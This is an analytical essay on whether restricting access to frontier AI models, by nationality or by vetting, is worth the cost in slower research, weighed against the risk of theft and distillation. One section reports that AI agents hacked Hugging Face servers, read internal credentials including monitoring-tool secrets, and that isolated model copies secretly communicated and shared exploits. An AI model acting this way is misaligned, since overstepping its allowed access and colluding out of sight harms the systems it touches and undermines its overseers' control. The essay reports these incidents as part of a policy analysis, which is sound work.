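Other accounts offer less evidence. Security researchers told TechCrunch in July that they used Chinese open-weight models. AI guardrails were hindering both network defenders and researchers who look for weaknesses by attacking systems, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, which reprinted the opening of the TechCrunch story. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that White House adviser David Sacks had cited 15 critical bugs that the Chinese model Kimi K3 fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. That number came from one developer, not from a test.

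These anecdotes show that some people switch and that the open models were good enough for some of their work. They can't show how common switching is, because people whose requests went through had nothing to report. They also concern security work. AI researchers refused by Fable 5 could switch in the same way, but apart from their complaints about blocked requests, there is little record of what they did next.

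Usage counts cover far more people, but they don't show why people switched. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. But the two figures are months apart, and the Fireworks figure comes from a fundraising announcement.

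Cloutier and colleagues called the previous two months a breakout period for open models. Those months followed the June order against Anthropic, but open models were also getting better. Cloutier and colleagues considered Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, capable of much of the coding work that had made Anthropic rich. Open models are often cheaper too, and Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much per token as Opus 5.5 when it came out in October. As with foreign encryption products in the 1990s, the causes are hard to separate. A better measure would be how often customers send a request to an open model just after a closed one refuses it, but nobody seems to have published that.

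Some customers leave because of data retention rather than refusals. To run its new safety filters, Anthropic stores Fable 5 requests and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a violation. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model for this reason, though employees could still use other Claude models.

### Three months behind

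How much a person loses by moving to an open model depends on how far behind it is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a single index of test results to compare models over time. For each open model, he took the day its weights became public and looked back to the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well:

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
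|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag grows every day until a better open model comes out. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its lag had reached 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. An American organisation that can't use Chinese models would therefore be about three months further behind.

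Other measures put the gap in a similar range, but it changes quickly. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* estimated four months. At its launch in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another index, three points behind the leader, Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, as EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported. Newer closed models probably explain most of the change, though the index's tests also differ between versions.

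Raschka's figures compare open models only with closed models sold to the public. If company staff use models another three to six months ahead, a researcher using the best open model is six to nine months behind them. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency at choosing experiments doubles every three months. On that trend, the researcher would need four to eight times as much chip time to get the same result. This assumes open models are no further behind in this skill than they are overall, which their test scores don't show.

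Closing off access may also slow the open models. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. In the autumn of 2026, after American companies tightened their defences against this, Chinese companies went about two months without a major release. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that many people took the lull as proof that the companies had depended on distillation, but sees Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample.

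Kimi K3.1 Pro is a weak counterexample because it is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, according to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that made both models. If K3 had learned anything from American models, K3.1 Pro would have inherited it. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own design. A model trained from scratch since the defences tightened would be better evidence.

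### Employers and rivals

No company or government agency appears to have published figures on hiring or departures after the June order. The order lasted 19 days, which was probably too short to make many people change jobs. Moving abroad wouldn't have restored a foreign researcher's access, because the order covered foreign nationals everywhere. She would have needed an employer with its own strong model, and American companies with such models might have received the same order next.

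A lasting nationality rule would give foreign researchers much more reason to leave. Those who left would take what they know with them, so a rule meant to protect American models could spread the methods for building them. Some researchers would presumably stay and use a fallback model, since salary, chips, colleagues and family also matter. How many would leave is unknown.

A rival's gain is easier to estimate. In the high case, where 40% of staff lose access to the newest model, the leading company ends a year about 34 days behind where it would have been. A rival that started 93 days behind the leader and kept its pace would then be about 59 days behind it. In the low case, the rival would be about 84 days behind.

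This calculation assumes the control doesn't affect the rival. That was true of the order against Anthropic, which left OpenAI free to continue. But if a rival uses the restricted model for its own research, the control may slow the rival too, as Anthropic intended with its limits on frontier development. If the rival slows more than the leader, the gap between them will widen.

### How long a control lasts

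A control can also weaken over time, even if nobody changes the rules. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, each actor compares what an AI capability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it. After one company demonstrates the capability, it becomes cheaper to reproduce as chips and methods improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, including some the government doesn't want to have it.

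Suppose that the cost of copying a capability falls by two thirds every year, and that a control multiplies the cost by some factor. The extra time it buys, in years, is

delay = log(cost multiplier) / log(3)

A control that doubles the cost of copying a capability delays copying by about seven and a half months, and one that raises the cost tenfold delays it by about two years. These figures are invented, but they show that raising the cost has diminishing returns, because each further doubling adds only another seven and a half months. The control makes no difference to an actor already willing to pay the higher price, such as a large state. It matters only to actors for whom the capability is worth roughly what it costs to copy.

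Enforcement also becomes harder. If the number of actors to watch triples every year and each takes the same effort, a government that can handle ten times as many as today will reach its limit in about two years. If the total effort grows only with the square root of their number, the same budget will last twice as long. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly and using the extra time to build defences. He also suggests controlling the other things a person needs to cause harm with a model's capabilities, since these may stay scarce after the models are widely available.

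His framework is deliberately simplified and doesn't predict how many months a particular control will last. In one example from Raschka's data, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5. Kimi's weights were released on November 4, so even if the June order had stayed in force, anyone could have downloaded a model with higher general scores less than five months after the order began. The government was mainly concerned about hacking, however, which a general index measures poorly.

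A security control can keep a group of AI researchers behind even though the group eventually gets every capability the control restricts. If the group always gets models three months after company staff do, the staff will have a better model by the time the group gets today's best one. This disadvantage lasts as long as the control does. By contrast, a control meant to keep one dangerous skill out of circulation fails permanently once an open model has that skill.

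### Controls on Chinese models

People who switch to Chinese models may also face new controls. On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control list. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The technologies facing a ban include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve defence or central government.

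China's draft controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreign customers' use of them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order in June had restricted that kind of use. China would exempt technology that is already public and offer simpler licences for open-source exports. Exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

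The draft therefore doesn't affect today's open models. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights after the registration requirement began, and Beijing can't recall copies already downloaded. But if Beijing later applied the licences strictly to new models, foreign researchers would have to stay with older ones or use a service run from China. Such a service would poorly suit a team like Hugging Face's, which wanted to keep its data on its own computers.

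Moonshot has also limited its own model by removing cyberattack material from the training data, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so a security researcher who had switched to Kimi K3 would still have found the new model far more capable. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in, which a customer of a hosted model usually can't do.

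### The case for sharing internal models

Some people propose slowing AI research by requiring companies to offer a model to researchers at rival companies once they use it internally. Companies automate AI research partly to have better research tools than their rivals, and this rule would remove that advantage. A company could let a competitor pay to develop the best coding model, use that model, and spend its own money on data or chips. If every company reasoned this way, they would all invest less in automating research.

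Under the slowdown formula, sharing the leader's model slows the frontier only if the leader then invests less. Suppose the leader's internal model gives its staff a labour gain of 4x, while a rival has only a 2x model. Sharing the better model makes the rival's overall progress about 35% faster and leaves the leader's unchanged, so the industry as a whole speeds up at first. If the leader then invested less and its next model gave a gain of 3x instead of 4x, the leader would progress about 12% more slowly than without the rule, but the rival would still progress about 19% faster. The rival would slow down only if the shared model gave less than the 2x it already had.

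Companies also have other reasons to build models that are good at research. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and attribute its growth to coding and similar work. Models that do this work well would remain valuable products even if rivals could use them. For much of 2025, companies released their best models soon after their own staff began using them, so rivals could often buy nearly the same tools. The race to automate coding still sped up. This only partly tests whether companies would keep building such models if rivals could use them, because companies could still refuse to serve competitors. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI, whose staff had been using Claude's coding tool.

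The rule would also weaken the security that access controls provide. Thousands of people at other companies would gain access to models that even their developers had only begun to test, and rivals would have more chances to train their own models on the answers. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese ones could keep their best models private. Companies might also evade it by charging very high prices or by calling a model an experiment long after staff had come to rely on it. Sharing models only with outside safety researchers would avoid most of these problems and narrow the gap in access between those researchers and company staff, but would do little to reduce the competitive incentive to automate research.

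## What the controls protect and when they are worth their cost

A company that restricts its strongest models gives up some of its lead over rivals, partly to avoid losing all of it to theft. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely theft is and how much the lead is worth. The same controls may also stop employees and models from doing damage inside the company, and some people would welcome slower AI research for its own sake.

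### Stolen secrets and misused access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no confirmed theft of model weights had been publicly documented by December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government that stole a model would keep quiet about it and the company might never notice. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, judged that well-funded state hackers could already steal weights and that companies couldn't stop them.

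The known cases concern other secrets. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took thousands of pages of confidential material on the company's AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding then received a prison sentence of one day less than a year (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

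In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (US Department of Justice, 2026) says that OpenAI found the device behind a television about two days after it was installed. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, and the engineer was not authorized to attend them. He has not been convicted. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The company used its own models to work out where the device had come from, so a control that kept those models from its security staff could have slowed the investigation.

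Other insiders have reportedly misused access that a company gave them. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group was using Mythos Preview. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used details that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup, to help guess where the model was hosted. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme, mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code, though little is known about the case.

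These cases show that insiders are a real risk, but there are far too few cases to estimate a yearly rate. None appears to have depended on an employee having access to the newest model for research, so taking that model away from ordinary staff would probably not have prevented them.

Rivals can also narrow a lead through distillation, which needs no insider, so limits on a company's own staff do nothing to stop it. US agencies accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation of American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). IFP cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the US lead, which it puts at eight months. The industry has an interest in a high figure, but if the estimate is even roughly right, distillation already shortens American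 companies' lead by almost as much as a theft would.

### Models that exceed their instructions

The best-documented damage came from AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it days before OpenAI revealed its models' role, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

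IFP adds that isolated copies of OpenAI's models found ways to communicate and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. They then shared how to exploit the software around them.

Vetting staff would not have prevented any of this, because it did not require a disloyal employee. Limits on networks and credentials address the problem directly, but they restrict the agents that now do much of the research. TechCentral.ie reported that OpenAI admitted some of its new controls on testing would slow its work. Halving the agents' output would slow a highly automated company by about 23%, so companies have good reason to choose carefully which agents they restrict.

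The two kinds of risk can also combine. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that internal models increase the harm a malicious insider can do. An employee who couldn't break into a protected server alone might be able to use an agent to do it.

### Expert judgement about theft

Estimates of future theft rest on judgement. Dean used anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops, and reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. Respondents also largely agreed that companies would need government help to reach the top security level. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than other experts, or better informed.

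In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and helps improve security, but getting from Level 3 to Level 5 takes about a year even as a top priority, so most of the protection comes after the theft. The scenario is one plausible course of events, and its date is not evidence that a theft will happen then.

Dean also guesses that about 0.5% of employees with broad access to secrets were leaking them to a rival country in 2024, rising to 1% in 2026. Under his staffing estimates, that is about five people in 2024 and 20 in 2026. He considers the 0.5% figure roughly consistent with the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff.

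If 1% is right, modest limits on access would do little to keep secrets in. The chance of having at least one spy among *n* people, if each has an independent 1% chance of being one, is

chance of at least one spy = 1 − 0.99^n

| People with broad access | Expected number of spies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | almost 100% |
| 1,200 | 12 | almost 100% |
| 200 | 2 | 87% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
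| 69 | 0.7 | 50% |

Cutting off access for 40% of the 2,000 people would remove eight spies and leave twelve. If any one of the twelve can pass on a training method, the company gains almost nothing. A smaller group also makes each person easier to watch, which this calculation doesn't include. Stealing weights may take more than one spy, because a company can require two people to approve any copy.

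### The case for a slower pace

Slower research is usually considered a drawback of security controls, but many people in the industry think some slowing may become desirable. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Their main worry is that AI capabilities could start to improve faster than people can prepare for them. IFP gives biology as an example. An attacker mostly needs information, which AI can supply quickly, while defenders need vaccines, factories and equipment, which take much longer to produce. A slower pace gives defenders more time and helps companies keep their monitoring and control methods up to date with what the models can do.

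Slowing AI research could also delay new medicines and faster economic growth. IFP considered the risks plausible but hard to measure, and noted that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in capabilities as of August 2026. METR later found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which makes the worry more pressing. Under IFP's proposal, companies would move chips and people from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models, but only after crossing an agreed threshold. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

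Slowing one company achieves much less than slowing all of them. Suppose two companies are level, and a control slows one of them by 9.4% for a year. The other still reaches each new capability on schedule, so the public gets no extra time to prepare. If the control slowed both, they would get there about 34 days later. A company six months ahead of everyone else could delay the frontier by 34 days on its own, but it would lose that much of its lead.

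IFP proposes five criteria for policies on automated research:

- They should target only development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They should slow the spread of existing capabilities as little as possible.
- They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks of automated research prove small.
- They should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
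- They should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The June order against Anthropic does badly on most of these. It covered harmless uses along with dangerous ones, led the company to cut off all its customers, and left competitors with comparable models free to continue. Critics dispute whether Anthropic is especially cautious, but the order would have been equally lopsided against any other company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that without a shared standard, each company has to negotiate alone with the government and the burden falls unevenly.

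A rule that binds every company is harder to create. IFP thinks the threat of legal action could enforce such a rule within the United States today, though the rule might put American companies behind Chinese ones. An international agreement would need technology to check how other countries use their chips, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it.

### Who controls the best models

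A company that protects its best models from spies by limiting access to a few people may make those people dangerously powerful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People trying to seize power have historically needed soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate, and some have refused. AI systems that can do these people's work would weaken that check. The dangers they describe include a small group gaining exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities and a model having a hidden loyalty to one person.

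This is a serious objection to the severe cuts that would make leaks unlikely. With 69 people, the company would have a 50% chance of having no spy, but only those 69 people would be in a position to notice an abuse or refuse to take part in it. IFP also lists concentration of power among the risks of automated research, though it calls such risks speculative. As the gap between internal and public models grows, the company that owns the internal models could gain a large economic advantage, or a more specific one in hacking or persuasion.

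One reply is that theft also concentrates power, possibly in a government with fewer checks on it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want strong information security, partly because an intruder or insider could tamper with a model's loyalties. They also recommend giving several independent groups access to powerful capabilities so that none has exclusive control.

Another reply is that a company can limit who gives orders to its agents without limiting who sees what the agents do. Outside auditors could read the logs, and safety staff could study the model. A rule requiring two people to approve certain uses would also restrain the chief executive, if executives were not exempt. Together, these measures could make the best models harder to misuse than in a company where hundreds of people can start any task unobserved.

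These replies depend on oversight that mostly doesn't exist yet. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident like the one in July, and it recommends mandatory incident reports and stronger whistleblower protection. RUSI criticises an American executive order that gives the government early access to models above a classified threshold. The European Union can also demand access, but under published law. Secret criteria for access are a particular problem because outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made for security or to gain power.

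### A break-even sum

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the lead a control costs with the lead it protects. A simple sum, with invented inputs, shows what matters. Suppose a company leads by six months and a theft would erase the whole lead. The company adopts a control for a year, which doesn't affect its rivals. If the control slows it by 9.4%, it loses 0.094 × 12, or 1.13 months of lead. A theft would cost it six months, so the control breaks even if it reduces the chance of theft that year by 1.13 / 6, or about 19 percentage points. In general:

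reduction needed = slowdown × length of control / lead erased by a theft

The table applies this to three slowdowns: 2.6% and 9.4% (the low and high cases in the earlier example, where 40% of staff lose the newest model) and 26% (where the whole company falls back to an older one). Each figure in the table is how many percentage points the control has to take off the chance of theft.

| | 2.6% slowdown | 9.4% slowdown | 26% slowdown |
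|---|---|---|---|
| Theft erases the whole lead | 5 | 19 | 52 |
| Theft erases half the lead | 10 | 38 | More than 100 |
| Rivals also speed up by 3% | 11 | 25 | 58 |
| Harm by the thief is as bad as losing six more months | 3 | 9 | 26 |

A control can't remove more risk than exists. Suppose the consensus in Dean's polls meant an 80% chance of theft spread evenly over the five years from 2025 to 2029. The chance in any one year would then be about 28%. A control that prevented two thirds of thefts would lower that chance by about 18 percentage points, nearly enough to justify the 9.4% slowdown. On these assumptions, even a control that stopped all theft would not justify the 26% slowdown. The consensus was also about theft from any American company, so the chance for a particular company is lower.

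The basic calculation slightly overstates how much a control must reduce the chance of theft to be worthwhile, because a month lost to the control doesn't matter if a theft erases the lead anyway. If the chance of theft remained 30% even with the control, the reduction needed to justify the 9.4% slowdown would fall from 19 to 13 percentage points.

A theft might erase only half the lead because a thief also needs chips. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks the hardware to serve many customers. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. By Greenblatt's formula, a company with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute would improve its methods at about 35% of the leader's rate, even if the stolen model made its staff equally productive. The leader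 could therefore rebuild some of its lead after a theft, unless the thief kept stealing.

If a control drives researchers to other companies, the leader loses progress and its rivals gain some. The table's 3% figure for this effect is invented. Including it more than doubles the threshold for the mildest slowdown but raises the threshold for the worst by only about a tenth. Displacement therefore matters most for controls that otherwise seem to slow research only slightly.

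The calculation is also sensitive to the size of the lead. With IFP's figure of eight months, the threshold for the 9.4% slowdown is 14 points. It rises to 38 points if the lead is three months, which is close to the gap Raschka measured for open-weight models.

The calculation so far has counted a month of lead as valuable in itself. A lead helps safety if the company uses it to test models more thoroughly or to move chips to safety research, as IFP hopes, but not if the company keeps racing. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, which shows that companies may not use a lead to be more careful. If the lead does little for safety, losing some of it to a control does little harm to safety. Theft would still matter because the thief could remove a model's safeguards, so even a small reduction in the chance of theft would be worthwhile for the public. Someone who wants a slower pace might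 accept the control even if it prevented no thefts. The company would still lose sales, which helps explain why it might choose weaker security than the public would want.

### Controls that cost less

Controls that protect weights without taking models away from researchers seem to offer the best tradeoff. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo published by IFP, recommends hardening every interface to the weights, including those that staff use, and limiting how fast data can pass through. Most researchers could keep using the newest model, but algorithmic secrets would remain exposed. If these measures slowed the company by 0.5%, for instance, they would only have to reduce the chance of theft by one percentage point to be worthwhile.

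Leaving use open also allows misuse, as the reported access to Mythos Preview shows. But a company can shut down an account once it discovers the misuse, whereas it can't recall a stolen copy of the weights.

Companies and governments could also develop stronger protections now and switch them on later. Nevo argues that this wouldn't in itself slow AI progress. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a secure data centre large enough for an enterprise to run models would cost $277–345 million, or about half a percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Such a site would be too small to replace a company's training clusters, and Nevo expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions. A small site could still hold the models that most need protection, and IFP suggests using one to test models that might try to escape. Isolating those tests would restrict far fewer agents than OpenAI did in July,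 when it shut down a whole training service.

The main choice in protecting secrets is between barring nationalities and vetting individuals. Supporters of a nationality rule can point to the engineer in the OpenAI case, who is a Saudi national, and the accused in the Google case, whom TrojAI's report describes as a Chinese national. But restricting the use of two models, as the June order did, would not have stopped anyone from copying documents or hiding a microphone. To keep secrets from foreign staff, a company would have to exclude them from the research itself, which would be much more disruptive. A nationality rule also does nothing about citizens whom a foreign government recruits or blackmails.

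Vetting can slow research much less than a nationality rule. If vetting left only 5% of staff without the newest model, it would need to reduce the chance of theft by about two percentage points in the high case to be worthwhile, compared with 19 for a nationality rule that excluded 40%. Nevo points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for screening private employees, although AI companies may need changes to employment law before they can do the same.

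Nobody knows how many spies this screening would catch. *AI Security Priorities* warns that ordinary background checks may fail against people who work for capable states, and Klaus Fuchs passed British security checks before he went to Los Alamos. A company would still need to watch for unusual copying and search its meeting rooms, which it can do without removing anyone's access to a model.
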